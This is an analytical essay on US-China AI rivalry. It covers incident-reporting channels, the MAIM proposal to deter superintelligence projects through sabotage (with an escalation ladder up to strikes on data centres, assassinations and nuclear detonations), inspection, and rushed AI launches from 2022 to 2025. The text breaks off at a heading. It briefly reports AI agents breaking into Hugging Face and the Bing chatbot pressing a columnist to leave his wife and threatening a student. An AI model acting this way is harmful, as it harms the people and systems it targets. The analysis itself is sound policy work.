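The United States gave up biological weapons during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union did not. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 the Americans, the British and the Soviets signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made drugs and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

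Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had only hidden their work better. Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, however, after its leaders had expanded it, so his account is evidence of what its scientists believed but not of the leaders' reasons.

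Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered. Soviet biologists had told the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and this brought money to a science that Stalin's government had crippled. The armed forces wanted the weapons in any case. If these were the main reasons, the Soviet programme would have grown even if Moscow had believed the American renunciation, and its disbelief was a convenient justification. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American counter-intelligence made things worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

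Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also a weak signal. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and had nuclear weapons for deterrence, so the United States gave up something it did not value much. It also kept its defensive research, which looks from the outside like the early stages of making a weapon. A Soviet analyst who doubted Nixon's word was mistaken, but he had no easy way to find that out.

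Western governments were also slow to discover that the Soviets were cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a biological weapons accident, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

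The episode supports American officials who would not trust a Chinese promise without inspections, but it also shows the danger of Chinese officials treating every American promise as a deception. A data centre is easier to find than a vaccine plant that secretly makes biological weapons, but a satellite can't show what its computers are training. AI's commercial value makes limits harder still, because neither country could give up advanced models as easily as Nixon gave up biological weapons.

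### A channel without agreed alarms

Mythos, an Anthropic model that could break into computer systems, alarmed the American and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. American officials had shown little interest in the Geneva dialogue after Trump took office, but before his visit to Beijing in May they began to explore an emergency channel.

The talks resumed in September, alongside negotiations over tariffs. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led them. Under this arrangement, the officials who bargain over trade and chips also discuss AI safety. This may help the Chinese side raise its main grievance without derailing a separate safety meeting, as it did in Geneva. But it also lets either government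 withhold safety talks to win trade concessions.

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next round is set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Chinese statements call it an AI dialogue. A few days later, Guo said that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

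Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo suggested that a government should send an alert when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI.

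These thresholds would produce very different numbers of alerts. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in would have met Triolo's threshold if the platform had been Chinese, but it might not have met Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of.

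A vague threshold for reporting accidents is dangerous because it makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a hospital's network and think there is a 30% chance that someone sent it deliberately. An attacker would use the channel to pass the intrusion off as an accident 10% of the time. If both governments followed a clear rule, the Americans might report 90% of real accidents, and Chinese officials who heard nothing should raise their estimate of an attack to 79%. If the rule were vague and the Americans reported only 30% of accidents, the estimate should rise to just 36%. The worst case is when Chinese officials assume the clear rule while Americans follow the vague one. An American official then decides that a minor accident is not worth a call, and the Chinese treat the lack of a call as strong evidence of an attack.

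In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences. China's public summary of the agreement did not list these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

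Six days after the speech, the American commerce department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which had let Chinese companies use the hardware without buying it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing blamed the new limits on divisions inside the American administration and therefore wanted to stay close to Trump. If she is right, Chinese leaders avoided the common mistake of treating a rival government as a single actor, and could see the limits as hostile without concluding that Trump was hostile.

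Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

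Two days after the summit, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

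## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects

The United States and China have so far tried to restrain each other with export controls and talks. In March 2025 three Americans proposed a harsher method, the threat of sabotage, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

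*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that powerful states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them, whether or not anyone plans for it. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and suggests ways to make it less likely to end in war.

### Why a state might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. A rival that kept control could use the system to design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. Losing control would endanger everyone.

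Wildeford, writing with Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that one country could gain such an advantage while the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that even a small lead could become overwhelming once AI systems did the research without people, a step they call "intelligence recursion".

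Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that does nothing survives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of launching it. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 102, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize worth 910. A country that falls behind in the race to AGI has no such protection. The leader would dominate it if the AI obeyed, and ruin both countries if it did not.

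Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks on AI projects to escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the power plants or cooling systems that serve data centres.
4. Missiles or aircraft destroy the data centres, although they think this would probably be unnecessary.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* extends the list to assassinating researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which would burn out electronics across the United States.

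Large data centres are easy targets because the heat they give off makes them hard to bury. A government that expected to lose its project to sabotage would therefore have less reason to rush. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 99%.

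That calculation leaves out the danger of a wider war, and a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. If the threat applied mainly to intelligence recursion, the rival might also choose a less dangerous way to develop AI.

### What outsiders can see

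A country can sensibly carry out such a threat only if it knows what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres but may miss the advances that matter most. The signs they can track may also lead a country to overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress.

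| Visible sign | Innocent activity that could cause a false alarm | Dangerous project that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and heat | A chatbot service with millions of users | Training spread across many smaller sites |
| Purchases of advanced chips | Stocks for a national cloud-computing service | A new algorithm that needs fewer chips |
| Movements of leading researchers | Hiring for a commercial product | Researchers who remain in their usual jobs |

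Algorithmic progress is hard to see because it leaves data centres looking the same. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model lets a data centre train twice as many such models with the same chips. DeepSeek's R1 caught Washington off guard partly for this reason.

Outsiders can't easily tell what AI chips are being used for, because the same chips can run a chatbot for customers one day and automated researchers the next. They may also mistake a company's work for its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

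A country that fears sabotage has reason to understate its AI progress, so its rival should give little weight to claims that progress is slow. Better spying would give the rival a more accurate picture, but a spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal its methods too. A country that catches a spy cannot easily tell whether he came to measure progress, steal methods or prepare an attack.

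### When a 1% chance seems enough

Poor evidence is especially dangerous when leaders think a rival's success would be catastrophic. Let *C* be the loss from a strike and *L* the loss if the rival succeeds. If a strike is certain to stop the project, it looks worthwhile when the rival's chance of success exceeds *C*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 times *C*, the threshold for striking is 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 strikes would be mistaken, because only one of the rivals would have succeeded. A government that accepts these values would still think the policy reasonable, since 100 strikes are as bad for it as the one loss they prevent, but the countries attacked by mistake would disagree.

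Nuclear weapons raise the threshold. Suppose a strike causes a direct loss of 1, the rival's success would cause a loss of 100, and the strike has a 10% chance of starting a war that also causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from the strike is then 11, and the threshold is 11%. If the strike has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the threshold doubles to 22%. This is realistic because the rival might continue in underground or scattered data centres. Kennedy faced the same problem in 1962, when his air force could not promise to destroy every missile in Cuba.

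The threshold for attacking is lower when the attacker would lose less by it. Covert sabotage with a loss of only 0.1 and little danger of war would seem worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of the rival's success, assuming the sabotage worked. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this would also tempt a government to strike on weaker evidence.

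Patell and Guest point out that a government may be unsure whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States will get that power first, and whether it would use it to destroy its rivals' independence. If the government puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance that all three happen is 10%, just under the 11% threshold. An American commitment that reduced the last figure to 30% would reduce the overall chance to 6%. Under a 1% threshold, the commitment would have to reduce that figure to 5%, which would require far more trust.

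They suggest, for example, training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. But they acknowledge that a promise may mean little once nobody can punish the country that breaks it, and that the country's leaders may change. Reassurance about American intentions would also not reduce the danger of the Americans losing control of their own system.

### War over a choice the rival can make

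The political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when a country attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. They distinguish between power that comes from economic growth and power that a government chooses to build, for instance by developing a weapon. If everyone can see that choice, there is no war. The government knows that its adversary would attack before the weapon was ready, so it does not build the weapon, and the adversary has no reason to attack.

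Monteiro writes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war over such an investment "requires uncertainty" about whether the state is making it. If the investment may be hidden, a government is tempted to finish the weapon in secret. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. They also find that preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming when such wars are more effective. An effective threat deters most states from arming, so a larger share of those that still look suspicious are not arming.

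Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could keep the peace if both countries could see each other's projects clearly. With poor visibility, the same threat could lead to attacks on countries that had held back. The theory also fits AI less well than nuclear weapons, because companies develop AI for profit. An American president could find that private research had shifted the balance of power without any government deciding that it should, and seeing the shift happen would not give the president an easy way to reverse it.

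The threat must also be credible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take the risk if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

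Uncertainty sometimes discourages war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises models that assume states know how power will shift, because real governments have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. A model that includes this uncertainty predicts fewer wars. This does not contradict Debs and Monteiro, because they consider a different kind of uncertainty. A government can be led to attack when it is unsure whether a rival has a secret project, but it can be persuaded to wait when it is unsure whether the project would give the rival decisive power.

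### What inspectors could change

Hendrycks and colleagues include inspection among their measures for keeping MAIM stable. A hypothetical example illustrates how much it might help. Of 1,000 foreign AI projects, 100 are real bids for superintelligence. Satellites and spies detect 90% of the real bids and raise an alarm over 10% of the innocent projects, while inspectors detect 99% and raise an alarm over 1%.

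| | Satellites and spies | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent projects that cause an alarm | 90 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance of a real bid after an alarm | 50% | 92% |
| Chance of a real bid without an alarm | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistaken strikes at an 11% threshold | 90 | 9 |
| Mistaken strikes at a 1% threshold | 900 | 9 |

If a government strikes when it sees at least an 11% chance that a project is a real bid, it strikes only after an alarm, and inspection prevents nine-tenths of its mistaken strikes. If the threshold is 1% and there are no inspectors, it strikes every project, because even one that causes no alarm has a 1.2% chance of being a real bid. The threat then deters no one, since a country that holds back is attacked as readily as one that races. Inspectors change this mainly by missing fewer real bids, which makes the absence of an alarm better evidence that a project is not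 a real bid.

These inspectors are far better than any that exist. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. This would move AI towards the bottom row of Jervis's table, where peaceful and aggressive preparations look different, but it would not reveal a commercial laboratory close to superintelligence.

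Hendrycks and Khoja hope that AI systems could inspect data centres and that governments could verify where chips are. Arnold objects that the inspection tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. Counting chips would also miss better algorithms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the laboratories, who might notice them. But disclosure can show two competitors that they are nearly level, which in some race models makes both cut back on safety.

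### The dispute over red lines

In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on noticing dangerous progress in time to stop it. He fears that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow governments to agree on earlier limits.

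They regard a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help as a clear reason to intervene. But laboratories may approach that point gradually. Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. Delaney warns that a country could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exactly defined limit. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that limit. If talks fail, they add, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. But they also claim that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack. An unexplained training failure might discourage a laboratory, but a government cannot learn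 another's limits from it without knowing who caused it. Runaway AI agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face, could also leave traces that look like a rival's sabotage.

Security measures are equally ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, this would amply confirm its belligerence. A country that feared theft or sabotage might do the same. The United States has good reason to protect its best models from Chinese spies, but better protection also means that China can see less.

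MAIM's proponents mainly argue that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and proponents think clearer threats, talks and inspection would make a mistaken attack less likely. This is a good reply to critics who want none of these measures, but it is weaker against those who want talks and inspection without preparations for sabotage, because those preparations could make attacks easier before anyone agreed to be inspected.

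Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three happening. Whether he would welcome that outcome depends on how harmful a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how much he would mind sharing the future with China.

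### Is the period before superintelligence the most dangerous?

MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence for some years while governments build something more stable. In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same book that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety and security, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

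Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 2% a year, the risk is about 6% over three years and 18% over ten. Shortening the period from ten years to three would be worthwhile only if hurrying added less than about 12 percentage points to the risk of an equally harmful accident. If inspection cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, the ten-year risk would be only 2%, and hurrying would gain little.

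The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a successful first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons or keep their controls off computer networks. If he is right, governments have less to fear from a rival's success than MAIM assumes, but this would reassure them only if they believed it. Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's RAND critics, points out that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, so a false belief that a rival is about to disarm them could still lead them to attack.

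## AI products launched early because of a rival, 2022–2025

AI companies have repeatedly hurried products to market because of a competitor, though no government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project. Executives have explained some of these decisions publicly or in court. Much of the other evidence comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously, and their accounts need more caution.

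### ChatGPT and the chatbot Anthropic held back

In mid-November 2022 OpenAI's managers told staff to release a chatbot in about two weeks. The New York Times reported the following February that this confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a stronger model due in early 2023. The chatbot would run on an improved version of an older model. Some executives feared that other companies would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted user feedback that could improve GPT-4. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified the rival as Anthropic, writing in The Atlantic that OpenAI had heard rumours it was developing a chatbot.

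Both reports rely on unnamed sources. OpenAI may have released a chatbot to get feedback, but that does not explain the two-week deadline.

Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders had worked at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report based on unnamed sources and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), they asked OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and left when that failed.

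The rumour about Anthropic was true. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began selling access in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So OpenAI seems to have been right that Anthropic had a capable chatbot but wrong about how Anthropic planned to use it.

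The mistake was easy to make, because a company can have a finished chatbot whether it plans to launch it or hold it back. The rumour was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic intended to launch, just as a military build-up is weak evidence that a state plans to attack, because a frightened state would arm too.

Anthropic explained why it had held Claude back after ChatGPT had appeared, and a company short of computing power might also have waited and later given a nobler reason. Nobody knows how long Anthropic would have held Claude back. OpenAI's fear of being upstaged was reasonable, even if Anthropic was a poor reason for it, because OpenAI had other rivals. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on 15 November, though it withdrew Galactica within days because the model invented facts.

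According to Hao and Warzel, some employees were uneasy about the rush. Preparing GPT-4 had already stretched the company, and its tool for monitoring how people used its products was only months old and unfinished. Others thought the risk was small because OpenAI had already tested and refined the underlying model. The evidence that OpenAI did little to prepare for misuse is stronger than the evidence that it skipped any particular safety test.

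OpenAI also launched the chatbot without telling the nonprofit board that was supposed to oversee the company. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the board found out from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Both testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. Toner is the more independent witness, because Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*).

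OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The night before, the company's president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a press account on the blog New Savanna (2023). The chatbot had a million users in five days. Brockman's forecast helps explain why OpenAI prepared so little and gave little thought to how its rivals would react. Its larger error was misjudging how the launch would affect other companies, above all Google.

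### Google's code red

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google already had the technology. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal, two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to open a chatbot to the public. Executives refused, saying the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and the two left to found their own chatbot company.

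Google had commercial reasons for caution as well. CNBC reported that its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that wrong answers posed a greater "reputational risk" to Google than to a small start-up. A chatbot that answered questions directly also threatened the advertising beside Google's search results.

After ChatGPT's success, Google saw delaying its AI products as riskier than releasing them, even though ChatGPT had not made Google's own chatbot any more accurate. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its reviews of new products.

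Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on Monday 6 February 2023, just one day before an event held by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor (Heng, 2023, *AI chatbots push Big Tech into competitive dash*). Google's promotional material included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 8% of its market value that day, or roughly $100 billion.

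When Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard got a fact about astronomy wrong, investors were more likely reacting to signs that Google was behind and rushing than to the error itself, since ChatGPT often made similar mistakes. A flat presentation in Paris the same day added to that impression. The Week's *2023* notes that Google did not think Bard was ready for the public.

Bard opened to users in Britain and the United States on 21 March. The following month Bloomberg reported, from internal messages and unnamed employees, that one worker had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team that found Bard was not ready. Gennai said on the record that she had instead added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to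 senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment.

Google was right about ChatGPT's ability and popularity, but the threat to its main business was less immediate than the code red implied. Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Executives could say that search kept growing because they reacted quickly, and the revenue figures alone cannot show whether they are right.

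### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft had a different motive. Its Bing search engine had a tiny share of the market, and an early version of GPT-4 offered a chance to take some of Google's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google. He read his rival correctly, because Google did rush. He also meant to frighten Google, whereas governments in a security dilemma usually regret frightening a rival.

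Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group on 7 February, and the chatbot soon behaved strangely in long conversations. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per session, after finding that long sessions confused the model.

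In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had advised Microsoft not to rush the new model into Bing without more training. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had also deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). The India deployment is the clearest case from the period of a company skipping a specific safety step, though it was a trial in one country.

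### What Claude's delay could tell a rival

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed these launches in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Toner worked while serving on OpenAI's board. They applied the idea of costly signals to AI and sorted such signals by when and how the sender bears the cost.

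| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | An example from the paper | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses reputation or support if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | Perhaps nobody will punish a broken promise |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Building large testing facilities | A company in a hurry also needs to test its products |
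| Instalment costs | Keeps paying over time | Continuing to let others verify its AI systems | The rival must be able to see the payments |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but may earn the money back | Making models easier to interpret | The investment may simply improve the product |

The last column is not part of the paper, which concentrates on how governments and companies can use such signals.

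Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited. They wrote that the company had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. They were less impressed by OpenAI's signals. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them, but the rush that followed ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

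The delay cost Anthropic money, but it could not reassure OpenAI in November 2022 because Anthropic had not yet made it public. To influence OpenAI, Anthropic would have had to say something like "we have a chatbot and will not release it before June unless somebody else releases one first". That would have been risky, because OpenAI could have decided that it had until June, or that it should launch at once while Anthropic was bound by its promise.

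Anthropic released Claude within four months of ChatGPT. The company's conduct is good evidence that it did not want to launch first, but weak evidence that it would stay behind once a rival had launched.

### The paper and Altman's removal

Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper in an email that The New York Times saw and Futurism summarises, and said she had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The rest is less certain. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays an account in The New Yorker, from one unnamed source, that Altman tried to have Toner removed and misled some directors about what others had said. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

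On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of the company's employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and Helen Toner lost her seat on the board.

The evidence fits poorly with the idea that a paper about restraint led a safety-minded board to dismiss a reckless chief executive. Toner wrote afterwards that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison, 2023). She said in court that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came to her with concerns about Altman's honesty (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had held those concerns for about a year, so they predate the paper.

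The directors had also argued for more than a year about who should fill the board's empty seats. In a passage that Willison quotes, the essayist Gwern suggested that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority that he could have used to appoint allies. This would explain why a few pages in a think-tank report mattered so much, but it is an inference from how the votes were divided.

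Even so, product releases contributed to the dispute. The India deployment was one of the warning signs that led the board to act, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Hao told Tech Policy Press that OpenAI had always had internal drama but ChatGPT raised the stakes. Testimony from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, is an example of how a commercial race can limit a board's choices. She said Altman was at times deceptive, yet she wanted him to stay because she feared OpenAI would fall apart.

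### GPT-4o and the resignations of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in real time, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported, from unnamed employees, that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event. Its unnamed sources also said that a later analysis found GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI's own assessment, published in August, had rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release.

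The two sides agree that the testing was rushed but disagree about whether that weakened it. Google had announced the date of its conference months earlier, so nobody misread its plans. OpenAI gave up testing time for a one-day lead in publicity, which is hard to defend as protection against a dangerous competitor.

Sutskever resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike followed that week. They had led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said OpenAI had not given the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because he made it under his own name and gave up his job over it, although he later joined Anthropic. He was criticizing years of priorities and did not tie his departure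 to GPT-4o's tests.

### DeepSeek and Gemini 3

When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman praised it on X as impressive for its price and promised to deliver better models. "We will pull up some releases," he added. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Altman had said ten days before his post, however, that o3-mini would arrive in a couple of weeks. He may have moved up other releases, but his post alone does not show that DeepSeek changed any release date.

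Sam Altman seems to have judged DeepSeek accurately. Answering questions on Reddit that week, he said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. R1 was a strong model, and anyone could download and test it, so he did not have to rely on rumours as OpenAI had with Claude.

Companies did not return to longer testing when they had better information about their rivals. A company has as much reason to hurry when a rival really is close as when it wrongly believes one is. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess recent models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had found more efficient ways of testing, including automated ones, which may be partly true.

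Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman declared OpenAI's own "code red" in a memo to staff around 1 December, according to several news organisations that obtained its contents. He told employees to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

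The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI managers had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the company had been preparing the model for many months and that the code red had not set its release date. Both accounts can be true. The employees reportedly wanted a better product, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI skipped safety work. The code red also delayed some products, which Google's code red three years earlier had not done.

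Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's business less than the company had feared. He had judged Google's model correctly but overestimated how quickly users would leave for it.

### The case for releasing early

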